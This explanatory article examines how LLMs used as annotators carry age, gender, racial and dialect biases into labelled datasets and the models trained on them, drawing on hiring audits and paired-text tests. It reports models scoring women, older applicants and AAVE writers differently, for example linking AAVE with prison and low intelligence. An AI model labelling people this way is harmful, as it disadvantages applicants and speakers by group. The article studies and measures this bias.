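# How LLM annotators can pass social biases into labelled datasets and the models trained on them

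## What is an LLM annotator, and what counts as bias in its labels?

Annotation means attaching labels to texts, such as marking a review as positive or negative, a comment as hateful or harmless, or a job application as suitable or unsuitable. Researchers and companies use the labels to count texts of each kind and to train software that assigns the same labels automatically. Until a few years ago, people did most of this work by hand. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of it. They can follow labelling instructions written in ordinary language, and an LLM annotator is an LLM prompted with such instructions to assign labels or scores to texts or other items. LLMs learn from huge collections of human writing, which contain stereotypes, so their labels may treat people differently by age, gender or race. A model trained on those labels may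 do the same.

### From prompt to deployed model

For example, a firm might have 200,000 old job applications but no record of which ones were good. It wants software that sorts new applications into "suitable" and "unsuitable". Someone at the firm writes a prompt describing the job and the two labels, and sends it to an LLM with 20,000 of the applications. The LLM labels each one, and no recruiter labels any. The firm's engineers use the applications and labels as a dataset to train a much smaller model to match the LLM's labels as closely as possible. The trained model then screens every new applicant without the LLM.

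*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment service that uses an LLM as an annotator. The LLM compared 168,772 pairs of vacancies and résumés on eight points, such as job title, skills and seniority, and a small model trained on the results now serves recruiters. In an earlier version, the LLM did the matching live. The developers moved it offline because each comparison was slow and cost money, and because the outside provider capped the number of calls. For a much larger collection, *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that using an LLM to label all of FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million.

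The recruitment model reproduced the LLM's labels 88.6% of the time on new data. Because this figure measures agreement with the LLM, a model that learned any prejudice in the labels would score higher.

### Why people label this way, and how many do

In a survey of people who build language software, 94% of those who had ever run short of labelled data said that a lack of it was still a limiting factor (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025, *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*).

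LLM labels are also cheap, though how cheap depends on the model. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid 8.3 cents per human label and about 0.1 cents per LLM label to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They then trained small models on each kind of label. With three of the four base models, some 25,000 LLM labels gave better results than 3,800 human ones, at roughly a tenth of the cost. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports costs per example of about £0.41 for crowd workers, a quarter of a cent for an LLM on one's own hardware, and $0.36 for a top commercial model, which saves little. Putting more items in each prompt lowers the cost. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, estimate that coding 100,000 tweets on four questions costs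 about $337 with one tweet and one question per prompt, and under $50 with 25 tweets and all four questions per prompt.

LLM annotators are faster than people mostly because they can run without a break, while people stop after eight hours. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people need one to two hours per 100 examples, or roughly a minute each, and an LLM needs seconds to minutes per example, so the two can be close on a single example.

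Bias in LLM labels matters because the labels are otherwise good enough to use, judged by the usual measure of agreement with human coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 LLMs and three human coders label the same texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, they scored 0.61 with one another, and every LLM except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them.

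*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 2,143 papers from leading social science journals, published between 2022 and late 2025, and found that 27, just over 1%, prompted an LLM to measure a social concept, nearly all of them by labelling data. Most of the 27 used the labels in their main analysis. Yet of the 93 papers on LLM annotation reviewed in *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), 85 recommend it, at least under some conditions.

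The largest users of LLM annotators are LLM developers, who need to pick good training text out of the web. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) write in *propella-1* that this selection has relied mainly on quality scores from small models since FineWeb-Edu appeared. For *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rate the educational value of 450,000 web documents and trained a small model on the ratings. They then ran the small model over 24.5 billion documents in a day and a half, which is about 54,000 documents for each one the LLM rated. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used an LLM to label 104.6 million documents and trained a model about a sixtieth of the LLM's size on those labels.

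### The terms, with one worked example

A hard label is a single category, such as "suitable", while a soft label gives a probability for each category, such as 0.7 suitable and 0.3 unsuitable. Hard labels lose information, since applications with a 0.51 and a 0.98 probability of being suitable both get the label "suitable". To recover some of that information, Chekin and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on the LLM's hard labels, then trained the small model on both those labels and the mid-sized model's probabilities.

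Reference labels are the labels an annotator's output is compared against, and they come from people or from records. Suppose the firm uses its recruiters' verdicts on 1,000 of the applications as reference labels. The figures below are invented.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | 200 |
| Suitable, according to the recruiters | 400 | 100 |
| Suitable, according to the LLM annotator | 408 (51%) | 72 (36%) |
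| Unsuitable applicants with the label "suitable" | 24 of 400 (6%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Suitable applicants with the label "unsuitable" | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The group gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often two groups receive a given label. Here it is 51 minus 36, or 15 points. The recruiters found half of each group suitable, so their verdicts don't explain the gap. If the trained model later shows a gap of 18 points, 15 of them are inherited bias, the part of the gap that was in its training labels but not in the reference labels. The other 3 are amplification, which requires separate tests to establish.

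The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that wrongly get the positive label. Here the positive label is "suitable", so the rate is the share of unsuitable applicants who are labelled suitable, which is 6% for younger applicants and 2% for older ones. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, but in comment moderation it can mean that a harmless post is removed. Someone who checked only this rate would conclude that the LLM annotator makes fewer mistakes about older applicants, even though it wrongly labels 30% of suitable older applicants as unsuitable.

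### What "bias" can mean

People use the word for at least three different faults in labels, and a dataset can have any one of them without the others.

Sometimes "bias" means that a label changes with an identity cue although nothing relevant to the task has changed. An identity cue is anything in a text that suggests a person's group, such as a name, a pronoun, a graduation year or a dialect. In a paired-text test, researchers check for this bias by having the LLM label two versions of a text that differ only in the cue and comparing the labels. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested for racial and ethnic bias this way, by swapping the names in 211 short biographies and by writing 35 texts in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. People can disagree about whether a change is relevant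 to the task. A name is irrelevant to almost any job, but a graduation year also hints at experience, so changing it from 2014 to 1988 isolates age only if the rest of the résumé makes the person's experience clear.

Bias can also mean that errors fall more often on one group, as they do on the older applicants in the table. This can happen even when identity cues don't affect the label. Suppose the LLM annotator marks down applications that list job titles that went out of use in the 1990s. Changing the name or the graduation year would not change the label, so the paired-text test would find no bias, but older applicants would still be marked down more often. Only a comparison with reference labels would reveal this.

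The third sense of bias concerns the people who judge, while the other two concern the people the labels describe. Suitability is a matter of judgement that an applicant's file can't settle. If younger recruiters accept a chatty cover letter and older recruiters don't, labels that always match the younger recruiters' judgements reflect only one group's view, but calling those labels errors would mean siding with the older recruiters.

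Vague prompts leave a lot of room for this. In 29 of the 50 measurement tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt asked whether a post was "offensive" without saying what that meant. The recruitment service had a similar problem with seniority. Of the 39 cases where its recruiters and the trained model differed, 34 concerned whether a candidate's seniority fitted the vacancy. Chekin and colleagues suspect that some recruiters call a candidate "senior" whom others would call "mid-level". Such differences between individual recruiters don't show whether recruiters of different ages or genders disagree.

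### Why a high accuracy score settles little

In the table, the LLM annotator agrees with the recruiters on 928 of 1,000 applications, or 92.8%. Agreement is 95% for younger applicants and 84% for older ones. The overall figure mostly reflects the younger group because four-fifths of the applications came from them.

A label that depends on a name can be even harder to detect from accuracy. If only borderline applications flip, say 3 in every 100, accuracy changes by at most 3 points, and it may not fall at all if the recruiters' own verdicts lean the same way. Bias towards the majority's view is the hardest to detect, because labels that follow that view always count as correct when a majority vote decides the reference labels.

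Even a fair-sized overall score can cover quite different mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues trained models on labels from two LLMs and got broadly similar overall scores. One set of models made about 2.2 false positives for every hostile comment it missed, the other about 3.2. (These are errors about comments, and the comparison does not break them down by who wrote them.)

Small samples make the problem worse. Desai and colleagues mention human checks on as few as 50 posts out of 68,000. A group that wrote a tenth of the posts would contribute about five to a check that size, too few to show bias in how its posts are labelled. Törnberg therefore thinks the standard check, comparing LLM labels with a small human-labelled sample, is unlikely to reveal the effect of names and dialect.

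### Random and systematic errors

If an LLM annotator gets one label in ten wrong, whatever the application contains, its errors are random and the trained model has no pattern to learn from them. With enough examples, the model learns a probability of 0.9 where it should have learned 1, but it still picks the right category. Random errors make a model erratic when examples are few and blur real differences between groups, but more data helps.

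A systematic error follows something in the text. If the LLM annotator marks down every career break, then career breaks predict the label, and the trained model learns this as it would learn any other regularity. More labels only teach it more exactly. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the point as a sum:

$$\text{expected error} \approx KL(P \parallel P_S) + E\left[KL(P_S \parallel \hat{P})\right]$$

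$P$ is the true probabilities of the labels given a text, $P_S$ is the probabilities that the LLM assigns them, and $\hat{P}$ is the probabilities that the trained model has learned. $KL$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $E$ is the average over the datasets that the LLM might have produced. Adding labels shrinks the second term, which is the distance between the LLM and the trained model, but doesn't change the first term.

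Asking the LLM to label the same data again doesn't remove bias. Chekin and colleagues had their LLM label 5,000 pairs five times, and all five runs agreed on between 86.7% and 98.7% of pairs, depending on the point of comparison. For the two points with the least agreement, they took a majority vote over several runs. Voting reduces random variation between runs, but if the LLM labels a pair wrongly because of a career break, it will make the same error in all five runs.

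A systematic error in an LLM annotator's labels creates a gap between groups when whatever causes the error is more common in one group, as career breaks are among women. An annotator that is too strict with everyone also makes a systematic error, but it may treat both groups alike.

### Human labels are a comparison, not the truth

When an LLM's label differs from a person's, the LLM may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and instructions may allow both readings. Nakamura and colleagues clarified the coding rules for one task, and agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Much of the apparent error had come from a vague rule. Because the coders had no training or discussion beforehand, a practised team would probably have set a higher standard for the LLMs to match.

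More importantly for bias, agreement does not reveal a prejudice that both annotators share. If a recruiter and an LLM both mark down older applicants, they will agree with each other. Similarly, if a firm uses its past hiring decisions as reference labels, an LLM annotator that reproduces an old prejudice in those decisions will look accurate.

Human labels are also not always independent of a model's output. In the recruitment service, the LLM's labels matched 924 of 927 values that recruiters had recorded, but the recruiters had seen the trained model's prediction before they confirmed or changed it, and they recorded values only for selected cases. Chekin and colleagues rightly do not call the result accuracy. Crowd workers may also consult an LLM without saying so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected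 free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 reported having seen LLM-written responses. The survey asked about written answers rather than category labels, but a worker can paste a labelling task into a chatbot just as easily.

A paired-text test partly avoids this difficulty because it compares the LLM annotator's labels for two texts with each other, which requires no human judgement. However, it doesn't show which of the two labels is right.

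## Which age and gender biases have been measured in language models?

Most measurements of age and gender bias in language models come from studies of hiring. Researchers give a model résumés that suggest a man or a woman, or an older or a younger person, and ask it to score them, choose between candidates or suggest a salary. A model that scores résumés is working as an LLM annotator, so these results are directly relevant to labelling, but the studies don't test models trained on those scores. The gender gaps are mostly small, and their direction changes with the job, the model and the task. Far less research isolates age, and the largest study of age bias examines age and gender together.

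### Women and youth in online images and text

LLMs learn from internet content, which shows women as younger than men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, measured this with 3,495 English words for kinds of people, including occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". They collected the top 100 Google images for each word and paid 6,392 people to judge the gender and age group of the faces, three per face. These people judged women to be 0.37 of an age group younger than men. The seven age groups had unequal widths, so this figure doesn't convert neatly into years. In Wikipedia images, the difference was 0.71 of a group.

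People judging age from a face have to guess, and they might share the stereotype. Celebrities' ages could instead be calculated from public birth dates and photograph dates. Female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male ones in images from the film database IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia.

These age gaps don't match US labour statistics, which show no general pattern of working women being younger than working men. The share of women in an occupation was not significantly correlated with the median age of its workers in any year from 2011 to 2023; in 2023 the correlation was −0.046 across 594 occupations. The statistics don't give ages by gender within each occupation, so the direct comparison with Google's images covers only five broad industries. In sales, women were older than men in every year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined,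 but the images showed men as older. The production and service industries had the same reversal. This is good evidence of distortion at a broad level, but it doesn't show whether, for example, the female surgeons in the images are younger than actual female surgeons.

According to the paper's abstract, the age gap is starkest for occupations with higher status and earnings. The correlations behind that claim are between 0.08 and 0.11, so status or earnings account for about 1% of the variation in the age gap between occupations.

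For text, Guilbeault and colleagues looked inside nine language models. Such models represent a word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The researchers gave each kind of person $c$ two scores:

$$\text{gender}(c) = d(c, F) - d(c, M) \qquad \text{age}(c) = d(c, Y) - d(c, O)$$

Here $d$ is the average cosine distance, a measure of how far apart two embeddings point. $F$ and $M$ are sets of female and male terms ("she", "woman"; "he", "man"), and $Y$ and $O$ are sets of terms for young and old ("child", "teenager"; "adult", "elder"). A high gender score means that the word is closer to the male terms, and a high age score that it is closer to the old ones. For GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, sets of 50 sentences replaced the single words. Across the 3,495 kinds of people, the two scores correlated at 0.87.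 Words like "intern" were towards the young and female end, and "chairman of the board" towards the old and male end.

This correlation is very high, but age may not fully explain it. "Senior", one of the terms for old, also describes rank, and men hold more of the top ranks. Guilbeault and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with other terms, including "elderly" and "retired", so rank is unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

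The bigger limitation is that the models included Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT, which predate chatbots and can't follow a labelling prompt. Of the models the paper names, only GPT-4 could serve as an LLM annotator, and the researchers had less insight into how its embeddings work because it is a closed model. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence about the writing that LLMs learn from than about the labels they assign.

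People also associate women with younger ages and men with older ones. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated its workers' age as 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. The more male they thought an occupation was, the older their ideal hire was. Pictures strengthened the effect. Participants who had searched for an image of the occupation and picked one of a woman estimated its workers' average age as 5.46 years lower than those who had picked one of a man. If recruiters with this bias supplied the reference labels for an LLM annotator that shared it, comparing the two sets of labels couldn't expose the bias.

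### Résumés that GPT-4o mini wrote and scored

In the same paper, Guilbeault and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that people do use for labelling. In June 2024, they had it write 34,560 résumés, 20 for each combination of name and occupation. They used 54 occupations and 32 names, 16 female and 16 male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The prompt gave the applicant's name and asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and the total years of relevant experience.

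The résumés that the model wrote for women gave an age 1.6 years lower than those for men in the same occupation, a graduation date 1.3 years later and 0.92 fewer years of experience. Résumés written without a name fell in between. When the prompt let the model choose the applicant's gender, the men it invented were 1.3 years older than the women.

Writing résumés is a different task from labelling them, but some developers have an LLM both write and label their training examples. In a résumé dataset made this way, women would have nearly a year less experience than men in the same job, even before labelling.

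The researchers then had GPT-4o mini rate each résumé from 1 to 100 for its quality and its fit with the job title. Scores rose with the applicant's age. Older men got the highest scores, and older women scored above younger women. Among young applicants, women outscored men. The abstract mentions only the advantage of older men.

The effects are very small. With occupation and name held constant, scores rose by 0.04 points for each extra year of age, so a 60-year-old would score 1.2 points above a 30-year-old on a 100-point scale. The 1.6-year age gap in the résumés themselves would change a score by about 0.06 points. Scores rose by 0.04 points a year more for men than for women, which adds another 1.2 points over 30 years. These effects are statistically significant because the sample of nearly 40,000 résumés is large enough to make almost any difference significant.

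It's also unclear whether the model was responding to age itself. Older applicants usually have more experience, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score, and the reported regression controlled for occupation and name but not experience. Experience alone wouldn't explain why men's scores rose more with each year of age than women's did, but GPT-4o mini had written all the résumés and may have written stronger ones for older men. Only a paired-text test on finished résumés could separate these explanations. Without that test, the experiment is only suggestive evidence about how GPT-4o mini labels text, though it is convincing evidence about how the model writes.

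### Gender gaps that cancel out across occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on 16 November 2026, separates writing CVs from scoring them and tests newer models. The project began with a plan that Elass (2024) registered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Under the plan, LLMs would write and screen 45,000 CVs after being told that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender.

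Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, describes an experiment that used 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 résumés per occupation for each of six models. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers assigned gender at random in the prompts, then asked the models to score the applicants and suggest a salary.

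The résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. To find out whether this wording explained the scores, the researchers also ran a paired-text test, changing only the stated gender on a finished résumé. The models could score the same résumé differently after this change, and the wording they had chosen for women also affected the score.

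| What the models produced | Occupations | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Under about 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Score | Over 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| Score | All 98 | Almost no difference |
| Place on the shortlist | Under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points less likely |
| Suggested pay | All 98 | 1.6% lower |

Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says the models reflect the labour market. In his comments for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), he says they penalise whichever gender is the minority in an occupation. The penalties against women and men cancel out in the average, so a model can look fair overall without being fair in any occupation.

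The gender differences in suggested pay did not cancel out. Across all occupations, the models suggested 1.6% less for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000, and the difference reached about $186 a month in the occupations with the widest real gender pay gap. An LLM annotator could therefore pass a bias check on its suitability scores and still assign biased salary bands to the same résumés. One gender bias test isn't enough for a model that does several labelling tasks.

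A score difference of 2.7% sounds harmless, and the shortlisting result shows why it may not be. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that women score $\delta$ points less than men on average. A firm shortlists everyone above a cut-off that lies $z$ standard deviations above the overall average. Then, as long as $\delta$ is small,

$$\text{group gap on the shortlist} \approx \varphi(z)\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

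where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. For a shortlist of the top 10%, $z$ is 1.28 and $\varphi(z)$ is about 0.18. With invented figures of $\delta = 2$ and $\sigma = 10$, the group gap is about 3.5 percentage points. If the scores bunch more tightly, with $\sigma = 5$, it is about 7 points, and roughly 14% of the men make the shortlist against 7% of the women. The bias in the scores is the same in both cases.

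LLMs often give scores that bunch together. The average scores that Guilbeault and colleagues plotted for GPT-4o mini all lie in the mid to high nineties. Any firm that turns such scores into hard labels creates a cut-off between scores that are close together.

The experiment's design limits how far its figures apply to real job applications. Most applicants don't state their gender outright, and the results were less uniform when only a first name signalled it. Five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. The models also wrote the résumés themselves, in English and for American jobs. When the prompt supplied detailed education and experience, the résumés for men and women became more alike, though the bias in scoring remained. Asking the models to be neutral barely helped either. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender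 Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) adds that the experiments didn't follow actual recruitment, so they don't show how many women have lost a job or pay because of such bias.

Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented an earlier version of the project at a seminar in December 2024, under the same title as the registration. They reported that LLMs discriminated against women when screening CVs, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. Most of the six models in the published study didn't exist yet. Newer models may explain why the average gap is now near zero, but a different mix of occupations could also explain it.

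### Why hiring audits disagree

Some other audits have found a clear preference for men, and others a clear or slight preference for women. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) had three models, from Mistral AI, Salesforce and Contextual AI, rank résumés against more than 500 real job listings in nine occupations, including engineer, teacher and human resources worker. The models preferred male-associated names in 52% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. In a separate audit, most of the mid-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, also favoured men.

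*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) found that all 22 leading LLMs it tested favoured candidates with female names. The study gave each model a job description and two résumés suited to the profession, one with a male first name and one with a female first name, and asked for the better candidate. It presented each pair twice with the names swapped, so a stronger résumé couldn't produce a preference for one gender.

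In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models also favoured women, but they scored Black men lower than comparable applicants. The bias would change the chance of being hired by only a percentage point or two. *Auditing large language models*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, used real applications for teaching posts at a large Texas school district and changed the names and pronouns. The models' ratings slightly favoured women.

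| Audit | Models | Task | Gender result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | Three, tested by 2024 | Rank résumés for a job | Men favoured |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Score résumés it had written | Older men and young women favoured |
| An and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Score résumés | Women favoured |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Several open and commercial models | Rate real teaching applications | Women slightly favoured |
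| Rozado | 22, tested by May 2025 | Choose between two résumés | Women favoured |
| *Automating inequality?* | Six, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Score résumés and suggest pay | Depends on the occupation; lower pay for women |

Carrasco Farré thinks the cancelling penalties explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, and occupation is probably part of the explanation. If models favour whichever gender already dominates a job, they will favour men in an audit of engineers and women in an audit of nurses, and the two biases will largely cancel in an audit of both. The slight preference for women in the Texas applications fits this account, since most American schoolteachers are women.

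Other results don't fit the explanation that models mirror the labour market. An and colleagues found that women's advantage was consistent across job positions. In a Mexican study by Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), the scores favoured women applying to be chief financial officers, although men hold most of those jobs.

Some of the apparent difference in size comes from differences in task. If a model would score two résumés 90.9 and 91.0, an audit based on scores would report a trivial gap of 0.1 points, while an audit that makes the model pick one could report that it picks the second every time. Rozado's design is therefore good at detecting a preference but does little to measure its strength. The same is true of the 52% and 11% from Washington, which count how often a preference was statistically significant. Many annotated datasets consist of choices between two items, so a preference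 too slight to show in scores could decide a large share of their labels, wherever the two items are otherwise about equal.

Differences between tasks can't easily explain why a bias changes direction, though, and here the model itself seems to matter. The best evidence is the reversal in GPT 5.4's pay suggestions, because the other five models took the same test. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference for women comes from developers overcorrecting for bias during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. If mid-sized open models have had less of this correction, that could explain why they lean towards men, but this is a guess. Testing the role of post-training would require running the same résumés through a model before and after it.

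So occupation explains part of the conflict between the audits, and much of the difference in the size of the bias comes from the task. The model also has an effect, but it is poorly understood. None of the audits supports a general claim that LLMs favour either men or women. A firm can't use them to predict the direction of the bias in its own labels, or to correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to one group's scores.

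Of the studies here, *Automating inequality?* reports gender results for the newest models, but OpenAI and Anthropic had released successors by the time it appeared, and it included no model from Google. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 suggest jobs, but for only 24 simulated graduates, all Italian and under 35. Older results remain relevant to existing datasets, since labels that GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned in 2023 don't change when a better model comes out.

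### Age on its own

Guilbeault and colleagues did not isolate the effect of age, because age and experience varied together in their résumés. Cruz and colleagues came closer by changing only the age stated on a synthetic CV in part of their study. The scores changed, but they did not rise or fall steadily with age, and the effect differed between occupations.

A bias that rises and then falls with age is easy to miss. Suppose an LLM annotator raises an applicant's score by 3 points between the ages of 25 and 45 and lowers it by 3 points between 45 and 65. A straight line fitted through all the ages will have a slope of about zero, and a comparison of applicants aged 25 with those aged 65 will show no difference. GPT-4o mini's slope of 0.04 points a year is also an average over all ages, and it would be much the same if scores rose until 55 and dipped slightly afterwards. An audit of age bias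 therefore has to compare several age bands within each occupation, which requires many more résumés than a comparison of men with women.

Age also needs more care in the design, because changing the date of birth or graduation year changes what the résumé implies about experience. A 60-year-old with eight years of work history might score low because of the unexplained decades, but adding jobs to fill them would change the applicant's qualifications. One way around this is to list only the last ten years of work for everybody, as many older applicants already do, and vary the graduation year. The model could still treat a degree from 1988 as out of date for some jobs, which may be prejudice or a fair judgement depending on the job.

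Good measurements are lacking, but the question has reached the courts. According to Bot Mutiny, more than 15,000 job seekers have joined an age-bias case against Workday, which makes recruitment software. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them.

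## Does a name, a pronoun or a dialect change the label an LLM gives?

Yes, but how much the label changes depends heavily on the cue. When texts are rewritten in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, LLM annotators no longer label most of them professional. Swapping a White name for a Black, Asian, Arab or Hispanic one usually shifts labels by a few percentage points. Changing a person's gender has a clear effect in some models and little or none in others. Almost no studies have tested age outside hiring.

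### How a paired-text test works

The researcher starts with a text that has a blank for the identity cue. One of Törnberg's texts begins "Hi, I'm", leaves room for a name, and goes on "I enjoy quiet moments at home." Filling the blank first with "Emily" and then with "Tamika" makes a pair. The LLM annotator answers the same yes-or-no question about both versions, for example whether the person is confident. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the gap for pair $i$ and the average gap over $n$ pairs are

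$$\delta_i = y_{i,\text{Tamika}} - y_{i,\text{Emily}} \qquad \bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

An average of −0.03 means that the annotator answered yes 3 percentage points less often for "Tamika".

Different labels for one pair of texts don't prove that an LLM is racially biased. An LLM may answer differently when it gets the same text twice, and "Tamika" may have associations that other Black names lack. Running the pair again addresses the first problem, but the second requires testing more names and more texts.

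Some researchers report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose two versions get different labels. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a paper on LLMs that score customer service calls, reports it alongside the average size of the change in score. Neither measure shows which group the changes favour. If 6% of labels change in favour of women and 6% in favour of men, the flip rate is 12% but the average gap between women and men is zero. Random variation also causes flips, so a flip rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher knows how often identical texts get different labels.

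The last step is to correct for the number of comparisons. Törnberg compared 19 models on 39 questions for four minority groups, which makes 2,964 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 148 of them would look significant even if names had no effect. Törnberg used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest (a p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if names made no difference). It then keeps the first $k$ results, where $k$ is the largest rank for which

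$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}$$

On average, at most about 5% of the results it keeps should be false positives. Törnberg kept 116, so at this setting each needed a p-value below roughly 0.002.

### Names shift labels a little

Törnberg tested models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The name experiment used 200 first names, 40 for each of five groups, and produced just over 4 million answers. The questions covered ability, personality, character and employability.

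Most of the gaps are small, and they differ by group. On average, the models called people with Asian names intelligent 4.3 points more often than people with White names, and sociable 4 points less often. They called people with Hispanic names poor 2.2 points more often. They called people with Black names self-disciplined 6 points less often, the largest penalty in the experiment. Some gaps don't fit a stereotype. For example, 18 of the 19 models called people with Arab names angry less often.

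Only about 4% of the comparisons (116 of 2,964) were still significant after the correction. Törnberg gives as much weight to how often the models' gaps run in the same direction. For example, 18 of 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, by 1.2 points on average, but the gap was significant in only one. The experiment was too small to detect gaps of this size in a single model. Most models labelled about 3,000 pairs per question, or 750 per minority group if the pairs were evenly spread. If a tenth of those pairs got different labels, a gap would have to be about 3.6 points to stay significant after the correction.

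Agreement among the 18 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they learned from much the same internet text and all labelled the same introductions with the same names. Any oddity in the names would skew all the models' labels the same way. Törnberg chose names that a language model associated strongly with one group, and did not match them by age. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone very old, and the Arab names include Arlene, Shari and Rajesh, which are not typically Arab. There is good evidence that names change labels, but the size of any one gap is uncertain.

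### Dialect shifts them a lot

For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 short, confrontational messages in both Standard American English and AAVE. The AAVE versions had the same content but used features such as "ain't", double negatives and "be" for habitual actions. Törnberg did not tell the models the dialect or the writer's race.

| Question | Black name instead of White name | AAVE instead of Standard American English |
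|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |

All 19 models labelled the AAVE texts professional less often, by 14.5 to 98.8 points. They also rated the AAVE messages angrier, by 15.3 points on average, and 18 of them rated the messages more toxic. The contrast with names is partly due to the strength of the cue, since a name is one word and a dialect runs through the whole text.

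Whether all 77 points are bias depends on what "professional" means. Many employers use the word to mean Standard English, and an annotator that follows this convention labels text as they would. Törnberg objects that AAVE has consistent grammatical rules, so the penalty has no linguistic basis. That is true, and it makes the convention unfair, but the label still applies the convention correctly.

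This defence doesn't work for other labels, because grammar is not evidence of crime or intelligence. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, linked 22% of the AAVE introductions with prison and none of the standard ones. For drug use, the figures were 26.9% and 0.4%. Across all 19 models, the figure for "intelligent" was 17.9 points lower for AAVE. These results are the best evidence in the audit that LLM annotators apply a stereotype.

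Smaller tests on other texts point the same way. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of texts, each with an AAVE and a standard version, and made them choose between two jobs for the writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor over software engineer for 14 of the 15 AAVE texts and 8 of the standard ones. The other two models showed a weaker difference or none. The pairs are also less well matched than Törnberg's. In one pair, "exhausted" became "tired as hell" in the AAVE version, and the standard text in another contains "ain't".

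AAVE differs from Standard American English in both prestige and the race it suggests, so these tests can't show which of the two matters. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, added two Nigerian varieties that suggest the same nationality but differ in prestige. They put 260 sentences into four varieties and measured how likely ten open models were to follow each with positive or negative adjectives about a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten linked AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. Prestige therefore seems to matter as well as race. The study measured word probabilities rather than labels. An LLM wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native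 speakers checked them.

### The reversed result for hiring

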